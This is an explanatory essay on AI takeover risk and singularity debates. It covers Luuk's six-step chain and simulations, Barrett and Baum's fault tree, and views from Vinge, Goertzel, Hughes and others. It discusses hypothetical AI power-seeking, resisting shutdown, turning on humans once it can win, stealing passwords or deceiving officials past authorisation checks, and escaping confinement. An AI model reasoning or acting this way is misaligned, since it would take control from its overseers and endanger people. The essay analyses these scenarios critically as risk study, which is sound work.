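The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a related objection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it as saying that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. Someone could reply that a small bias is enough when there are many systems. If each of 100 AI systems had an independent 2% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one would try would be about 87%. However, if all 100 were copies of the same model with the same goals, the chance might still be close to 2%. Most systems that tried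 would presumably fail, unless they were far ahead of everyone else or many of them cooperated.

Tarsney (2025) partly answers these objections in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict very much, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether a seat in parliament or a laboratory gives someone more power depends on whether they want to change the law or cure a disease. But control of the whole world would help with either goal. Tarsney therefore finds convergence more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and an intelligence explosion might produce such agents. His result makes it more plausible that they would see power as useful, but they could still have goals or scruples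 that outweighed its usefulness.

### Would a superintelligence be kind?

Some people expect intelligence itself to make an AI moral. The young Yudkowsky believed something like this, and the idea remains popular. In a 2026 opinion piece for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suggests that we fear domination by machines because we project our own history onto them. Humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, he argues, and an AI need not inherit the resulting drives. He also finds that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and suggests that a far greater intelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating.

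By the same argument about evolution, an AI that did not inherit human greed might not inherit human sympathy either. Intelligent people may be kind partly because they have the same social emotions as everyone else, so their kindness is weak evidence about a mind without those emotions. Rafizadeh also says he is not using the traditional definition of intelligence. If he counts kindness as part of intelligence, an AI could still be superhuman at planning and engineering without being intelligent in his sense. Finally, he cites Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that engineers deliberately build something like maternal instincts into AI, which would be unnecessary if high intelligence reliably made an AI kind.

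A more careful version of the view is that perhaps there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands that something is objectively wrong will be motivated to avoid it. Bostrom replies that an AI could be excellent at means-ends reasoning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Or it might grasp them and feel some moral motivation, but have a stronger desire. On his account, superintelligences might still often turn out to be good, but people cannot assume this about a system just because it plans better than they do.

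Omohundro's argument does not require machines to develop new final goals. His chess robot never does, and all the trouble comes from the goal its builders chose. A 2026 essay in Persuasion rejects the whole discussion on the grounds that machines will not spontaneously "grow their own goals", but this does not refute Omohundro's argument.

### Good goals, and trade

If a superintelligence had good goals, instrumental convergence would work in people's favour. The system would still seek resources and protect its goals from tampering, but it would do so for the sake of human welfare. If thieves stole it and tried to turn it into a weapon, it would resist them just as the chess robot resisted the engineers who tried to stop it.

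Good intentions might not rule out rebellion, because a benevolent AI might decide that it could run the world better than people. If it permanently took away their power to make decisions, this would be an AI takeover even if everyone became healthier and richer. To avoid this, the AI would also have to value people's freedom to make their own decisions, including whether to correct it or switch it off. Researchers call a system that cooperates with such correction "corrigible".

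An AI with selfish or strange goals might also choose not to rebel, because it could get much of what it wanted by trading. Suppose trade would give an AI 60% of everything it wants, while rebellion would give it everything if it won and nothing if it lost. If it cared only about the average result, it would rebel once its chance of winning was above 60%. But an AI with modest wants might get 99% of them through trade, and it would then rebel only if its chance of winning was above 99%.

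Trade may not be enough to prevent conflict, because an intelligence explosion could raise the AI's chance of winning. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only to serve its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. He also describes how an agent that needs others' trust might make honouring its agreements one of its final goals and let them verify that it had done so. It would then keep its word even after it no longer needed them. But people would have to check its goals while they could still refuse the deal, and Thorstad notes that even current AI systems remain difficult to interpret.

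### Luuk's chain from superintelligence to catastrophe

An AI that wanted to take over would still need the means. In the November 2026 preprint *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu separates intelligence from knowledge and control. He defines intelligence as skill at choosing which ideas to test, given the same knowledge and computing power. Knowledge consists of facts that experiments have confirmed, and control is the set of actions a system can carry out.

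He illustrates the difference with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, and the later measurements that prompted the theory. A superintelligence would likewise start with the knowledge of its time and might have to do experiments to learn more.

Luuk breaks the path from superintelligence to catastrophe into six steps. He uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" to mean months to years.

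| Step | What happens | What a fast catastrophe requires |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent agent comes into existence | This has happened |
| T2 | The agent either has the knowledge it needs at the start (T2a) or lacks it (T2b) | Either, but T2b makes the next step necessary |
| T3 | If it lacks the knowledge, it gets it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b) | T3a, unless it had the knowledge already |
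| T4 | It turns knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b) | T4a |
| T5 | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe reliably | This follows |
| T6 | It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c) | T6a |

Luuk assumes fast misuse at T6, so he leaves the AI's motives for others to analyze. He focuses on knowledge and control, and describes three typical routes through the chain.

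On the first route, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past whatever protects it. For example, a military might connect its weapons to a computer network behind a single password. On the second route, everything the AI needs is digital. It can search for software flaws and test thousands of attacks at the speed of a computer, so both T3 and T4 could be fast. On the third route, the AI has to invent a physical technology, such as a new pathogen or material. It must then wait for laboratories to make and test things, and Luuk expects the fast route to fail at T3.

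### How much does intelligence speed up discovery?

Luuk supports the point about experiments with a formula. An agent chooses one hypothesis at a time from a pool, and a share r of the hypotheses are productive. The agent's skill, b, is a number from 0 to 1. With probability b it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore b + (1 − b)r. The more skilled of two agents, with skills b1 and b2, will find its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

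M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

Luuk uses 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a "regular" agent. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligence succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of its tests and the regular agent on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Dividing the first by the second gives a speed-up of about 4.8. Other values of r give:

| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Speed-up (M) |
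|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| Approaching 0% | Approaching 9 |

Choosing well gives no advantage if every idea works. When hardly any do, the regular agent succeeds only when its skill comes into play, and the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Luuk then simulated agents searching for discoveries, some of which they could make only after making others. He ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of skill. In some scenarios he added ten "chokepoints", discoveries that the agent could test only after a long wait for authorisation. The average times to finish were:

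| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

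The speed-up ranges from 1.8 to 8.9, below the ceiling of 9. The first two scenarios illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the regular agent wastes much more time. The superintelligence also takes slightly longer than before, so a large speed-up need not mean that anything happens quickly.

Whether the tests are physical or digital has a much larger effect. A perfect agent, with b at 1, needed 9.4 time units to finish in the digital domain and 902 in the physical. Most of this gap follows from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 units and a digital test takes one, although the physical problem was also more complicated.

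### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 follows from the numbers Luuk chose. No agent can have a skill above 1, and nobody has measured where a human research team would fall on this scale. If the less skilled agent had a b of 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and Luuk's simulations with such an agent produced speed-ups of up to 55. Each agent's skill also stays fixed throughout a run, so the model in effect describes what a superintelligence could do after an explosion rather than the explosion itself.

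All the agents eventually make roughly the same number of discoveries, and intelligence only affects how soon they finish. That assumption may be reasonable when comparing two engineers. But chimpanzees can't build rockets however much time they have, and a superintelligence might think of experiments no human would ever try.

Another major assumption in Luuk's simulation is that every ordinary test within a scenario takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. A superintelligence might design an experiment that tested many ideas at once, or replace a slow experiment with a faster one. Luuk replies that people would first have to validate any new method, which also takes time. He accepts that later tests could then become much faster, and that his simulation doesn't capture this. He also allows that an AI could run many experiments in parallel, but that wouldn't help when each experiment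 depended on the result of the last, and the AI would need to control many laboratories.

How long people have to respond also depends on how long one test takes in the real world. At 100 units each, the perfect agent's 902 units amount to about nine tests in a row. People would have most of a decade to respond if each test took a year, but only about two months if each took a week. A slow superintelligence might also still be much faster than its opponents. If it took one year to finish the physical research, a regular agent would take about nine. That might be a decisive lead, even though Luuk's definition would count the route as slow.

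In the digital domain, chokepoints delay the superintelligence by 41 units and the regular agent by 56, and the superintelligence still finishes first by a wide margin. They look especially effective against the superintelligence only in relative terms, because it takes 4.9 times as long with them, compared with 1.6 times for the regular agent. The simulated agents cannot get around the wait for authorisation, but a real AI might steal a password or persuade an official to approve its request. Luuk argues that deceiving one official would not be enough if several people had to approve the action through separate channels.

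Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck does not apply to purely digital routes. An AI that was only running code might complete nine or ten tests in a row in less than a day. The attack on Hugging Face was digital. Luuk's argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden takeover through new physical technology than against one through software flaws or weapons already connected to computers. His chain is also meant to be sufficient for a fast catastrophe, not necessary for every catastrophe, so breaking one link would block that route but not the slower ones.

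### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presented a similar list as a fault tree ten years before Luuk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), engineers first used this method to find the causes of failures in the nuclear industry. The tree starts with the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means every cause beneath it is necessary, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

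Barrett and Baum put six conditions under AND gates, so a catastrophe of this kind would require all of them:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People build a "seed" AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

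The last three are about motive, which Luuk covers in one step, T6. His chain gives more detail about means, because it separates getting knowledge from getting control. Barrett and Baum also include soft takeoffs, which are slow enough for people to intervene, whereas Luuk covers only fast catastrophes. But both accounts require the AI to do more than become intelligent.

Barrett and Baum modelled catastrophe, which is not exactly the same as takeover. They assumed, for their paper, that losing control of the future was not itself a catastrophe. A benevolent AI that ruled the world against people's wishes would therefore be a successful rebellion but not a catastrophe in their tree.

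They were also uncertain about how some of the causes combine. For example, they listed four kinds of safety measure that engineers might build into an AI before takeoff, and marked the gate above them "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI is about 6% if all four must fail to make it unsafe, and about 94% if one failure is enough.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly describes more recent work on catastrophic risk as hard to use directly for decisions such as which safety measure to fund first.

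### Multiplying the conditions

Combining the arguments about motive and means gives six conditions for a takeover after an intelligence explosion:

1. At least one of the resulting systems pursues goals in the world, rather than only answering questions.
2. Its goals conflict with human control, because attempts to make them safe have failed.
3. It expects to do better by seizing power than by obeying or trading.
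4. It has the knowledge it needs, or can get it in time.
5. It can gain control of enough computers, machines, weapons or people to use that knowledge.
6. Neither people nor other AI systems stop it.

A long list like this can make a takeover look very unlikely. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all six would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The result is sensitive to the individual probabilities:

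| Chance of each condition | Chance of all six, if independent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

These probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong. A company that was careless about its AI's goals might also be careless about passwords and monitoring. To see how much this matters, imagine that there are two equally likely worlds. In the careless world each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and in the careful world each has a 10% chance. The average for each condition is still 50%, but the chance of all six is now

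(0.9^6 + 0.1^6) / 2 = 27%

This is about 17 times the earlier result. The first condition still has a 50% chance, but if it holds, we are probably in the careless world, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both hold, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, as Carlsmith's are.

Correlation can also make a takeover less likely. If an AI with dangerous goals gave itself away early, people might guard their computers more closely. Suppose the second and sixth conditions each had a 50% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But if dangerous goals provoked such a strong response that the AI had only a 10% chance of getting past it, the chance of both would fall to 5%.

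An intelligence explosion could make all four of the later conditions likely together. A system far ahead of everyone else would find it easier to get knowledge and control, would be harder to stop, and would have less to gain from trade. The second condition depends much more on how people had trained the system, and on whether they had noticed anything wrong with its goals while they could still change them.

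## Why have many transhumanists wanted a singularity, and why have others not?

A superintelligence that did decades of research in a few years might give transhumanists much of what they want. It might cure diseases and stop ageing. Machines that assembled goods molecule by molecule could make most material things very cheap. People might expand their minds by connecting their brains to computers, or live without a biological body by "uploading", which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Minds that needed no air or food could also settle space much more easily.

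How much someone wants a singularity depends partly on what they think about death. People who consider ageing inevitable may see a superintelligence mainly as a source of useful inventions. But if ageing is a technical problem, everyone who dies of it before it is solved loses what might have been a very long life. Someone who didn't age and had a constant 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each year would live another 1,000 years on average. If they otherwise had 40 years left, a 5% chance of such a life would increase their life expectancy to 50 years, even if failure killed them at once.

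This reasoning, which resembles Bostrom's about what is lost through delay, counts only the gambler's years and leaves out everyone who would refuse the gamble or would otherwise be born later. It also assumes that the thousandth year of life would be worth as much as the next one.

### Vinge's hopes and fears

Vinge thought a singularity would happen if it was possible, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

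Vinge also expected attempts at control to fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could think for a year while 32 seconds passed outside, and would probably find a way to escape. He distrusted strict rules built into the machine as well. He thought any rules that worked would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

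Vinge thought the singularity could cause human extinction, and that this may not be the scariest outcome. Superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability, for example as components that only process signals. Some of these minds might be humanlike, but so single-minded that today we would put them in a mental hospital.

The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, which was part of the appeal of amplifying human intelligence with tools such as brain-computer interfaces and teams that combine people with machines. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer than AI, but could not. Enhanced individuals might become a "sinister elite", and because millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

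Immortality also troubled him. A mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a tape loop, while one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it once was. An immortal human might therefore become almost as foreign as a machine successor, though the human could at least have chosen each step.

### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson published the comments as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge noted that most people he talked to doubted machines could ever equal human minds. These commentators were more likely to doubt his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

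Bostrom thought the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world after a singularity discouraged people from trying to make that world go well. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so he thought people could learn something about the future by asking who would build it and what those builders would want.

Max More doubted that a singularity would be sudden. He questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and whether it would then transform the world within weeks. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence but have not used it to produce anything smarter. Even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent.

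The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because engineers can copy an AI a thousand times and test a different change on each copy, while cognitive scientists can't do this with a brain. More's point about the wider economy is better, and Luuk's work on slow physical experiments supports it. Although More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", he looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself. Someone can share all the other transhumanist goals without wanting or expecting an intelligence explosion.

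The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate people. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly do not compete for the same things. Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth with humans.

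Some people wanted a singularity partly because they feared the alternatives. The novelist David Brin saw three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discouraged risky exploration. He worried that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity would need to become wiser fast to survive. Vinge also thought self-destruction was quite plausible. But he warned that a singularity could itself destroy humanity, so Brin's first two futures might be the same.

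Vinge still expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". His worst case was a sudden takeoff during an arms race. Two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win forever, might take enormous risks in the final hours. In a mailing list post headed *Singularity*, Hanson wrote that most people would accept such changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson thought it was reasonable for Vinge to admit that the transition might be slower, but that Vinge had not given an argument for a fast one.

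### Kurzweil and merging with machines

Kurzweil shares Vinge's hope that humans will become their own successors, but he is much more confident that they will. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will merge with AI. He expects an AI to pass for a person in written conversation (the Turing test) in 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. In a Science Friday interview about the second book, he kept both dates but thought an AI would probably pass the test before 2029.

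Kurzweil expects people to be "a million times smarter" by 2045 because their brains will work together with computers in the cloud. He told TWiT, a technology podcast network, "It won't be us versus AI." A rebellion requires two sides, and he thinks the distinction between human and machine will no longer matter by then. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* compares his singularity to the film *2001*, and finds it less like HAL's rebellion than like the surviving astronaut's strange transformation at the end.

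But Kurzweil's own dates leave 16 years between humanlike AI and the full merger. During that time, many AI systems would exist outside anyone's brain, and companies would have good reasons to keep improving them. Unlike an AI in a data centre, a brain interface needs surgery or some equally delicate technology, as well as years of medical trials. So the merger might come too late to prevent a rebellion.

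Merging might also fail to keep people in control. If someone's thinking became a million times more powerful, almost all of it would take place in the machine part. The biological part might still choose the goals, but the machine part might come to make most of the decisions. The person might not notice, because the machine's suggestions would feel like their own thoughts. Engineers would have to make sure the machine part served its owner, which is close to the problem Kurzweil hoped to avoid.

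Some people would refuse to merge or be unable to afford it. They would have to live alongside others who were vastly more capable, and Kurzweil's argument gives them little reassurance. If the merged people kept ordinary human greed and tribal loyalties, the unmerged might have reason to fear them too.

### Moravec, Sutton and effective accelerationism

Some transhumanists would accept machines as heirs even if humans never merged with them, a view known as successionism. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he described a future in which humanity had lost its place to "its own artificial progeny" but insisted that this would not be oblivion. People already pass on much to their children through culture rather than genes, and inventions such as printing have made culture spread and develop much faster. If culture is what matters most about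 humanity, a machine might carry it on as well as a biological child could.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) draws a loose parallel between robots and evolution. The best robots of the time resembled simple invertebrates, and Moravec expected later ones to reach the level of reptiles and then mammals. AI has not followed this order very closely, since it learned to write essays before it could move around a kitchen as well as a cat. This slightly weakens the resemblance between AI and humans, because machines that had retraced our evolution might have turned out more like us.

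Moravec also described how a living person might join these heirs. A robot surgeon would remove a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a computer simulation that behaved the same way, until the patient's mind ran entirely on a machine. If the patient survived this, people could live on through uploading instead of being replaced.

The idea still has admirers among people who work on AI. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports on a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were lucky to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

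Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, thinks that a handover of power to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. His argument has four steps:

1. Humanity has no single authority that could decide to hold AI back.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. The most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

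The fourth step is doubtful, because the most intelligent people do not generally run the world. Even if all four steps were right, we would only know what to expect, not whether to welcome it. Sutton adds that people could think of these new minds as their offspring and take pride in them, but whether they should be proud depends on what those minds are like.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, calls for much faster technological progress. Many of its supporters mainly want people to have cheaper energy, fewer regulations and more wealth. Others argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that are good at capturing and using energy, and they care little whether those systems are human. However, a physical tendency does not by itself show which outcomes are worth having. An algal bloom that kills every fish in a lake, for example, is also good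 at capturing energy.

### What would make an heir worthy?

This was the main subject of Doom Debates' *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), a podcast episode from May. The host, Liron Shapira, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050. His guest, an accelerationist who writes as Lumpenspace, thought there was about a 30% chance that no biological humans will be left, and expected this to take two generations at most. But he thought the chance of a universe without anything of value was close to zero. He said humans would be "superseded" rather than eliminated, and that very little of what he values about humanity is shared with monkeys.

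Shapira also calls himself a transhumanist. He does not insist that his descendants have human bodies or genes, and he could accept uploaded people or other digital minds as "worthy successors". But he objects that people who accept such successors in principle often end up endorsing whatever conquers the world, even if it has no more value than a cancer.

Lumpenspace replied that a superintelligence would not be like that, because he rejects the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that as minds become more intelligent, they increasingly want more intelligence. He claims that their goals would not be boring, so they would never fill the universe with paperclips, though he does not claim to know what morality they would have. But he also said that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think. If so, he cannot know what it would find boring, or whether it would get bored at all. Humans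 may get bored because restless ancestors found more food, and an AI would not necessarily have a similar history.

Even a machine that always wanted more intelligence might make a poor heir. It could turn every planet into computers that designed better computers, without using them for friendship, music or anything else. Intelligence would be valuable in such a universe only if it was good for its own sake. A worthy heir would presumably have to share some other human values, though not all. Parents can accept children with very different tastes and politics, but few would want to leave everything to a child who enjoyed torture.

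It would also have to be conscious if the value of a life depends on what it is like to live it. A civilisation of machines might write symphonies and explore the galaxy without experiencing any of it. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so people might hand over the world to them and never learn whether they were conscious. Moravec's surgery does not settle this either, because a perfect simulation of the patient's behaviour, conscious or not, would say that the operation had worked.

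A conscious heir with admirable values could still take over by force. Children usually inherit after their parents die, and being happier or cleverer than their parents would not excuse killing them to inherit sooner. A fairer succession would need the consent of the people alive at the time. They might gradually choose to upload themselves or have fewer biological children, while anyone who preferred to remain human could do so. Getting everyone's consent would be very hard. If 99% of 8 billion people agreed to let humanity end, 80 million would still refuse.

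### De Garis and the artilect war

In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts that whether to build godlike machines, which he calls "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), will become the dominant question in world politics later this century. The "Cosmists" will want to build them, and the "Terrans" will oppose this. A third group, the "Cyborgs", will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He expects a war between Terrans and Cosmists that kills billions of people.

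In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis argues that Terrans will fear that artilects might exterminate humanity as a pest. If the Cosmists insist on building them, the Terrans will eventually try to kill the Cosmists to save the species. The Cosmists will expect this and arm themselves. De Garis notes that political violence killed about 200 million people in the twentieth century. He expects a much higher toll from this conflict because the weapons will be more powerful and humanity's survival will be at stake.

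De Garis told Vice that the Cosmists consider it human destiny to build artilects, and he does not regard them as villains. His account of the Cyborgs shows why Kurzweil's merger might not bring peace. He imagines someone adding a grain of sand, engineered to store and process information in its atoms, to a newborn's brain. The grain could have vastly more computing power than the brain, so he would no longer consider the baby human. Kurzweil might see the child as an improved person, but a Terran could see it as an enemy.

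The prediction depends on people dividing into hostile camps and on each camp controlling an army. People can disagree bitterly about something important without going to war over it, as they have about nuclear weapons. They might also compromise. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis's scenario with one in which the Cosmists leave Earth to the Terrans. Moravec thought that machines in space might then leave Earth alone for a while, but any peace would depend on their continuing to do so.

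If de Garis is right, however, the prospect of a singularity could cause a catastrophe before any AI rebels. If Terrans believed that an intelligence explosion was close and would kill everyone, they would have a reason to attack while they still could, and war might break out even if they were wrong.

### Goertzel's search for a good transition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked for principles that might make the transition go well. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, uses "Transcension" for any fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about. A singularity would be a very fast Transcension, but the change could also come slowly. He compared several principles that might guide a superintelligence:

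| Principle | Aim | Likely result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Hedonism | As much happiness as possible | Perhaps one endless wave of pleasure with no individual minds |
| Joyous Growth | Happiness, plus more numerous and complex patterns in the universe | Probable replacement by happier, more productive minds |
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Happiness, growth and choice | Their choices count, but other aims can outweigh them |
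| Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism | Choice first, with happiness and growth used to settle conflicts | Freedom to stay unhappy or stagnate forever |
| Cautious Developmentalism | Human life roughly as it is, with slow research into changes | Survival, with dangerous technology under strict control |
| Human Preservationism | The survival of the human race | No permission to become anything else, even if everyone wants to |

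Goertzel preferred Voluntary Joyous Growth. This principle gives a superintelligence a limited reason not to replace people against their will, because when choices conflict, it favours the one that leads to more happiness and growth. Suppose an AI counted one point for every happy mind and subtracted 100 for every person whose refusal it overrode. It would lose 808 billion points by replacing 8 billion people, including 8 billion for the lives lost. If it could make a trillion happy minds from the same matter, it would still replace them. A larger penalty would protect people for longer, but a superintelligence might always find a way to make enough minds to outweigh it.

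Goertzel chose such a general principle partly because he expected it to last. He thought an AI that rewrote itself many times might lose a specific rule such as "don't kill humans" but would be more likely to keep abstract values like growth and choice. He had no evidence for this, and proposed experiments on simple self-modifying systems to test it. An abstract value might also keep its name while its meaning changed. Goertzel himself thought a lust for power would be simple and abstract enough to persist, so the persistence of a value doesn't show that it is good.

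Goertzel did not expect an AI to have a lust for power unless someone programmed it in. Four years later, Omohundro described a chess robot that challenges this view, because it seeks power only as a way to win at chess.

In practice, Goertzel saw two main options, "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". AI Buddha was a self-improving superintelligence that followed his preferred principle. AI Big Brother was somewhat smarter than people, and was built to stay as it was and to stop anyone from creating dangerous technology. It would keep the world under surveillance, and in an extreme case it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. People would give up much of their freedom to this AI to protect themselves from other AI.

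He proposed that researchers first study less capable systems and then present their findings to the public. If self-improvement looked too dangerous, they would build the guardian and proceed slowly, but if it looked less dangerous than the alternatives, they would build superintelligence as fast as they could. He accepted that nobody could guarantee that people could keep living as they do now. Researchers could lie about this, launch the Transcension against most people's wishes, or try to persuade the majority that the benefits were worth the risk, and he thought only persuasion was ethical.

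Goertzel also considered whether humanity might choose a "good death" and make room for better minds. He saw a certain beauty in this, and thought it would be compassionate to let a species end itself if it wished. He said he did not want this to happen, but he considered a legacy of joy, growth and freedom more important than the human race lasting for millions of years. His view is close to that of the successionists, though he cares more than some of them do about what humanity leaves behind and whether people agree to humanity's end.

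### Hughes and democratic control

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) agreed with Singularitarians that machines with general intelligence were likely and probably very dangerous. But he wanted governments and the public to deal with the danger instead of relying on a small group of researchers, whom he described as three guys in their shorts in a computer lab.

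He doubted that designers could make an AI permanently friendly, because its motives might drift or it might edit them. His proposals included:

- international monitoring for AI systems that spread or act on their own
- licences for people or machines with dangerous abilities, similar to driving licences
- government ownership of the most powerful systems, as with nuclear weapons
- enhancement of human intelligence, so that people could keep up
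- a "social wage" that shares the profits of automation with people who lose their jobs
- legal rights for machines that can understand and accept the duties of a citizen

As an example of the threat, Hughes cited the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly infected up to two million computers that summer. When security researchers tried to study it, the infected machines launched a coordinated attack on them. The worm was far from intelligent, but it could defend itself, and Hughes thought even software only as clever as a cockroach could cause serious trouble.

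His approach addresses questions that the other positions mostly neglect, such as who would profit from superintelligence and what would happen to people whose work it took. But he recognised that an agency policing powerful AI would probably need powerful AI to do it, which he compared to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. Licensing would work only if governments understood the systems well enough to know which to restrict, and were willing to restrict their own.

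Hughes believed a good singularity was possible and looked forward to a life of leisure. But he thought some technologies might need to be banned, and did not accept that dying was always better than delaying the singularity.

### Is it a religion?

Hughes also saw a religious pattern in hopes for the singularity. Believers expect a sudden event that will end the old world, defeat death and bring abundance, and some are sure they will live to see it. He mocked this as a "techno-rapture of the nerds", though he admitted he had utopian and apocalyptic moods himself. In 1998, More had similarly written that the singularity combined technological excitement with Christian hopes for the end of the world.

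The resemblance does not show whether the predictions are true. An intelligence explosion depends on things like the returns to AI research, which are the same whatever people hope for.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about bias, because people tend to ask for less evidence when they want something to be true. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. According to PC Gamer, he takes about 80 pills a day in the hope of reaching "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives every year. If this fails, he plans to have his body frozen. He may have good reasons for his dates, but he also has a strong personal interest in their being right.

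Hughes thought the same bias explained an inconsistency among Singularitarians. When he pressed them, they admitted that a singularity might be a catastrophe, but they still wanted to proceed at full speed. Pessimists can also fall into a religious pattern if they are certain that the end is coming. Hughes contrasted them with sensible people who worry about nuclear war and work on arms control without being convinced that war will happen.

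Vinge openly suspected that he had become interested in the singularity because he hoped logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. When the young Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable, Vinge felt strongly drawn to agree. But he pointed out that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims about their goals, whether or not the claims were true.

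But he added that they are sometimes true, and that people should compare events with their predictions. In 1998 he suggested watching how engineers wrote large programs. If they kept using traditional methods, he would bet that progress would stall as the programs became too complicated to manage. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought a singularity was more likely. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line.

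## How has Eliezer Yudkowsky weighed the benefits of superintelligence against its risks?

Yudkowsky began as one of the most enthusiastic supporters of a rapid singularity but now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. His hopes for what a good superintelligence could do have changed much less than his view of how likely people are to get one.

### The case for speed

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced two new web pages to a mailing list. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the first included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The second was a guide to enhancing human intelligence. It started from what he called Algernon's law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change could have made our ancestors smarter without any drawback, natural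 selection would probably have made it already.

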